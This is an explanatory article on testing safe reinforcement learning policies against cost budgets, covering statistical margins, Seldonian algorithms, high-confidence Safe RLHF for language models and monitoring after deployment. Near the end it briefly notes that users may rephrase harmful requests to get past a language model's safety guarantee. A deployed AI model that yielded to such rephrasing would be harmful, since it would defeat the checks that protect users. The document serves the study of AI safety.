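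The violating policy is the right benchmark for this comparison because the designer is deciding whether to tolerate violations. If the law or a safety case fixes the limit, the designer can't make that choice, and the relevant loss is the smaller one, measured from the best policy that complies. The calculation is also inappropriate when the operator gets the reward and other people bear the harm, unless those people have a say in the value of h.

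## Test the policy before relying on the margin

Every margin rests on estimates, so a designer should measure the finished policy's cost on new episodes before deploying it, even if it was trained with the right limit. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot trained with PPO-Lagrangian to run under a speed limit, with an average cost limit of 25. When the finished policy ran for 10,000 new episodes, about 80% of them cost more than 100. Since costs are never negative, the average must have been at least about 80, more than three times the limit. A TRPO-Lagrangian policy with the same limit never went over 100. Each algorithm had only one training run, so this is weak evidence about which algorithm is better, but it shows how far a policy's cost can end up from its training limit.

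### How many episodes a test takes

The usual test for an average budget adds an allowance for noise to the average cost of n new episodes. The policy passes if

average cost + 1.645 × s / √n ≤ d,

where s is the standard deviation of the episode costs. With the factor 1.645, a policy whose true cost is above the limit passes at most about 5% of the time.

Suppose the delivery robot's true average cost is 23, which is 2 below the budget, and the standard deviation is about 20. After 271 trips the allowance is 2, so the robot passes only if its measured average is 23 or lower, and it has an even chance of that. It needs 619 trips for an 80% chance of passing.

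| True slack | Episodes for an even chance of passing | Episodes for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | 99 |
| 3 | 121 | 275 |
| 2 | 271 | 619 |
| 1 | 1,083 | 2,474 |
| 0 | impossible | impossible |

A policy whose true cost is exactly at the limit passes the test 5% of the time, no matter how many episodes the designer runs. Since the best policy usually uses its whole budget, a designer who trains to the exact limit should expect to fail the test even if the cost estimate was perfect. The margin therefore has to cover the underestimate and also keep the true cost somewhat below the limit. A designer who expects an underestimate of 3 and can run 619 test episodes needs a margin of about 5. For the robot, the extra 2 units of margin lower the reward by 0.2 per trip.

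A policy that passes the test may be less than 95% likely to be safe. Suppose that 90 out of 100 trained policies are just over the limit and the other ten have a slack of 2. With 619 episodes each, about 4.5 of the first group and eight of the second will pass, so more than a third of the policies that pass are over the limit. Better training or a larger margin lowers this fraction.

The test also assumes that the sample average is roughly normally distributed, which is a bad assumption when most of the cost comes from rare episodes. For example, suppose a policy has zero cost on 99% of trips and a cost of 3,000 on the rest, for an average of 30. There is a 37% chance that 100 test trips will include none of the high-cost ones. The measured average and standard deviation are then both zero, so the policy passes.

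Hoeffding's inequality avoids this assumption but needs far more data. If an episode can cost anything from 0 to 1,000, reducing the allowance to 2 takes about 374,000 episodes. When GS and colleagues used the inequality to certify rewards, the average reward over 10,000 episodes in one setting was 26.5, but the guaranteed minimum was −273.5.

### Testing a limit on single episodes

If at least 99% of episodes have to stay within the limit, the designer counts violations instead of averaging costs. A policy that violates the limit in 1% of episodes has a 4.95% chance of completing 299 episodes without a violation, so 299 episodes without one show with 95% confidence that the policy meets the requirement. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, gives the general rule that n trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/n.

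A policy that only just meets the requirement will usually fail this test. A policy that violates the limit in 0.5% of episodes passes 22% of the time, and one that violates it in 0.1% passes 74% of the time. Running 473 episodes and allowing one violation gives the same confidence, and raises the pass rate of the 0.1% policy to 92%.

When a policy is tested under several conditions, each test needs a stricter standard. GS and colleagues required a failure rate of at most 5%, counting an episode as a failure if its cost exceeded 100 or the task was unfinished. A car trained with TRPO-Lagrangian failed in 4.6% of 10,000 episodes. At 90% confidence, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound for that result alone is about 4.9%, which would meet the requirement. But they were testing nine combinations of sensor and motor noise, so they divided the 10% error allowance by nine. This raised the bound to 5.1%,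 and the car's policy no longer met the requirement.

All these calculations assume independent episodes. *READY or Not* (2026), which concerns AI agents in businesses, recommends counting the unit that the claim is about, so that repeated runs of one task don't count as separate cases. The difference can be large. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) checked whether restrictions on the grading environment changed the verdict on AI-written code, and found no changes in one group of solutions. The 95% upper limit on the rate of change was 4.95% of solutions if every solution was independent, but 11.29% of tasks if only the 25 tasks behind them were.

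The robot's trips on the same day share the same traffic. If the costs of two trips on one day have a correlation of only 0.05, then 600 trips over ten days give about as much information as 150 independent ones. Spreading the trips over more days would help more than adding trips on the same days.

### Algorithms that can return no solution

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, build the test into the learning algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a fictional character. The user chooses a measure g of undesirable behaviour, which is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable, and a tolerated probability δ. For the robot, g would be C(π) − 25. An algorithm a that learns from data D must then satisfy

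Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over the data. If many operators ran the algorithm on their own data, at most a share δ of them would get an unacceptable policy. The algorithm works in three steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to pick a candidate that should earn a high reward and also pass the test in step 3.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper confidence bound on g for this candidate. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or less, and otherwise return "no solution found".

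Step 2 amounts to choosing a margin. Suppose the second part will contain 600 trips, so the test's allowance is 1.34. A candidate with an estimated cost of 23.66 would just pass if the estimate were right. But the search favours candidates whose costs look low by chance. If the true cost is 1 higher, the candidate passes only 11% of the time. Doubling the allowance in step 2 lowers the target for the estimated cost to 22.3, and a candidate with the same error then passes 66% of the time. A poor choice in step 2 leads to more failed tests but doesn't weaken the guarantee, because step 3 uses separate data.

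An algorithm that must always return a policy can't give this guarantee when data are scarce. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) therefore proposes letting the algorithm return "no solution found", and suggests going back to the existing policy when that happens. An algorithm that always returns "no solution found" satisfies the guarantee but is useless, so designers should also compare how often algorithms find a solution. This fallback works for the robot, which can go back to the slow route, but an operator whose current policy already breaks the limit gains no safety by keeping it.

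Thomas and colleagues tested a Seldonian reinforcement learning algorithm on insulin doses before meals, using a detailed simulator of a person with type 1 diabetes. The algorithm could change the dosing policy only if it was confident that low blood sugar wouldn't become more common. Over 200 trials, it never returned a policy that made low blood sugar more common, and it improved on the initial policy with one to five months of data. A comparison algorithm without this requirement often made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised this. For a given amount of data, having no failures in 200 trials implies a failure rate below about 1.5% at 95% confidence.

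The comparison algorithm judged new policies from days recorded under the old one, using importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would take more often. This avoids running an untested policy but makes the estimates noisier. Suppose 5% of the robot's logged trips were fast and the new policy would take the fast route on 32.5%. Each logged fast trip then counts 6.5 times. The standard deviation per trip rises from 19 to 69, so the test needs almost 14 times as many logged trips as it would need trips run under the new policy.

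### A version for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply this design to Safe RLHF and its learned cost model. Training must keep

average cost + K × standard deviation

at or below a threshold, where

K = 4t/√B + 2t′/√n.

Here B is the number of responses in a training batch, n is the number of responses in the later safety test, and t and t′ are close to 1.28 for 90% confidence. The inflation factors 4 and 2 came from trial and error. With B = 64 and n = 4,000, K is about 0.69, almost all of it from the batch term. The safety test itself needs a slack of only about 0.02 standard deviations, so a designer with such small batches could probably use a smaller margin.

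In 30 trials at 90% confidence, each with 1,000 training samples, every candidate passed the test and none was unsafe on a large separate dataset. These results only just support the guarantee, since 30 clean trials put the failure rate below 9.5% at 95% confidence, and the guarantee allows 10%. In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues used 72,000 training samples and 4,000 test samples, and tried five thresholds from 0 down to −12. The new method met all five, while ordinary Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. They ran only one trial at each threshold.

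The margin didn't seem to make the model less helpful. When GPT-4 compared answers to 100 new prompts, it rated the new method's answer more helpful 55% of the time and Safe RLHF's 30% of the time. The published algorithm compares the bound on the raw cost with zero, so anyone who uses it with a nonzero threshold has to subtract that threshold first.

### Repeated tests spoil the guarantee

The 5% error rate applies to a single test. A designer who adjusts the margin after each failure and retests until a policy passes makes the test part of the optimisation. If every policy is exactly on the limit and each test uses new episodes, the chance that at least one passes is 40% after ten tries and 51% after 14. Adding more episodes to a failed test has a similar effect: a designer who checks the result after every 100 episodes, up to 1,000, will pass a policy on the limit about 17% of the time.

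Reusing the same data can do more harm, because later choices may be fitted to its quirks. This can happen whenever the test uses a fixed list of prompts, starting positions or recorded episodes. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated the effect on random data with no pattern to learn. Its simulated analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 variables, and kept variables that correlated with the answer in the same direction in both sets. A classifier built from 500 of them scored over 63% on the held-out set, although its true accuracy was 50%.

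The size of the correction depends on how much the designer learns from each test. Dwork and colleagues count the possible histories of results. If the designer sees only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass, the only possible history before each new try is that every earlier policy failed. The next policy therefore can't adapt to the details of the test data, so dividing the 5% by the planned number of tries is enough, even if every test uses the same data. For ten tries, each test needs 99.5% confidence, and a policy with a slack of 2 needs 1,168 episodes instead of 619 for an 80% chance of passing.

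If the designer also sees the measured cost, this correction is too small because many more histories are possible. The simplest remedy is to collect new data for every test. Another is Thresholdout, an algorithm by Dwork and colleagues that keeps the held-out data hidden from the designer. It returns only a confirmation that the training and held-out results agree or, if they don't, a noisy held-out result, and it stops after a set number of disagreements.

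The back-off search in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* also receives a numerical result after each test. Suppose the requirement is a 99% success rate and the search tries 18 policies that all fall just short. Each policy has a 0.27% chance of passing on 1,000 new simulations, so the chance that at least one passes is about 5%, even though each test has 99% confidence.

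A designer can search without restriction, then freeze the chosen policy and test it once on 1,000 simulations that the search never used. That test needs no correction for the 18 earlier ones. If the policy fails and the search resumes, the next final test is a second try. The designer can plan for this by allowing an error of 0.5% on the first final test, 0.25% on the second and so on, so the total never exceeds 1%. *READY or Not* sets a similar rule: a policy that fails isn't retuned on the test set, and any change made after seeing the results needs a new test.

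Failed tests can improve training. When a policy fails in some scenarios, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, add those scenarios to its training set, retrain it, and check the new policy on new random scenarios. If the computing budget runs out before a policy passes, the algorithm returns no solution. Their proof gives 99% confidence for each check but doesn't correct for the number of checks. This probably matters little in practice, since a policy had to succeed in well over 1,000 scenarios in a row. One that fails 1% of the time would pass with a probability of about 0.004%. They ran the same check on 25 ready-made policies for simulated walking robots, and 19 failed.

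### What to watch after deployment

A valid test covers only the conditions tested. In the tests by GS and colleagues, a PPO-Lagrangian car exceeded a cost of 100 in 3.7% of episodes without noise. Motor noise scaled to 10% of the signal's range barely changed this rate, but sensor noise of the same size raised it to 20%. A designer who expects worse sensors in use should test the policy with them.

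Testing on data from a later period can reveal changes over time. *Support-aware offline policy selection for advertising marketplaces* (2026) froze a set of pricing policies and replayed them on the next season's records. Four of the top five stayed in the top five. According to the paper, this doesn't prove the policies are safe in live use, because bidders may react to new prices. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that replayed records also leave out any work the old system turned away.

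It recommends deploying the new policy in stages. The policy first only proposes actions (the shadow stage), then controls a small share of the work (the canary stage). The canary stage matters more for a cost budget, because the cost of an action is only an estimate until the action is carried out.

Once the policy is in use, the designer should keep a running average of the measured cost and subtract it from the limit to get the remaining slack. Recording the cost that the training estimate predicts for the same episodes also helps, because the measured cost minus the predicted cost is the current underestimate. If the underestimate grows from 2 to 4 under a margin of 5, the policy is still within its limit, but its slack has fallen from 3 to 1.

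One bad month is weak evidence of a problem. With a true average of 23 and a standard deviation of 20, the average over 100 trips exceeds 25 in 16% of months. An alarm at 27 would go off in only 2% of months, but in 69% of months if the true average rose to 28. Averaging over several months would catch smaller changes, but more slowly.

| Pattern | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Over the limit from the start | The test conditions were unrealistic, or the policy passed by luck | Compare the test episodes with real ones |
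| Sudden jump | A change in software, sensors or tasks | Undo the latest change |
| Slow rise | Wear, or a gradual change in the tasks | Break the cost down by task and retrain on recent data |
| Steady average, but more very expensive episodes | The costs have become more spread out | Limit the cost of single episodes |
| Steady recorded cost, but more complaints or accidents | The cost signal misses some of the harm | Inspect episodes by hand |

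The designer should decide before deployment how to respond to an alarm. The robot can switch to the slow route while its operator investigates. Increasing the margin immediately may be a mistake, since in several of these cases it would hide a fixable fault.

### Harm that the cost signal never records

If the robot's sensor doesn't register scraped cars, a policy that scrapes cars can pass every test above with plenty of slack. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework doesn't address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. The safety test of Chittepu and colleagues has the same limitation, because the cost model that guides training also scores the test responses. Their guarantee also assumes that the prompts stay the same after deployment, but users may rephrase harmful requests to get past the model.

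Finding harm that the cost signal misses requires a check that doesn't rely on that signal, such as having people inspect a random sample of episodes. If 1% of trips cause harm that the sensor misses, a random sample of 299 trips has a 95% chance of including at least one of those harmful trips. The inspectors still have to recognise the harm, so they should look for anything that seems wrong, not only what the cost function lists.
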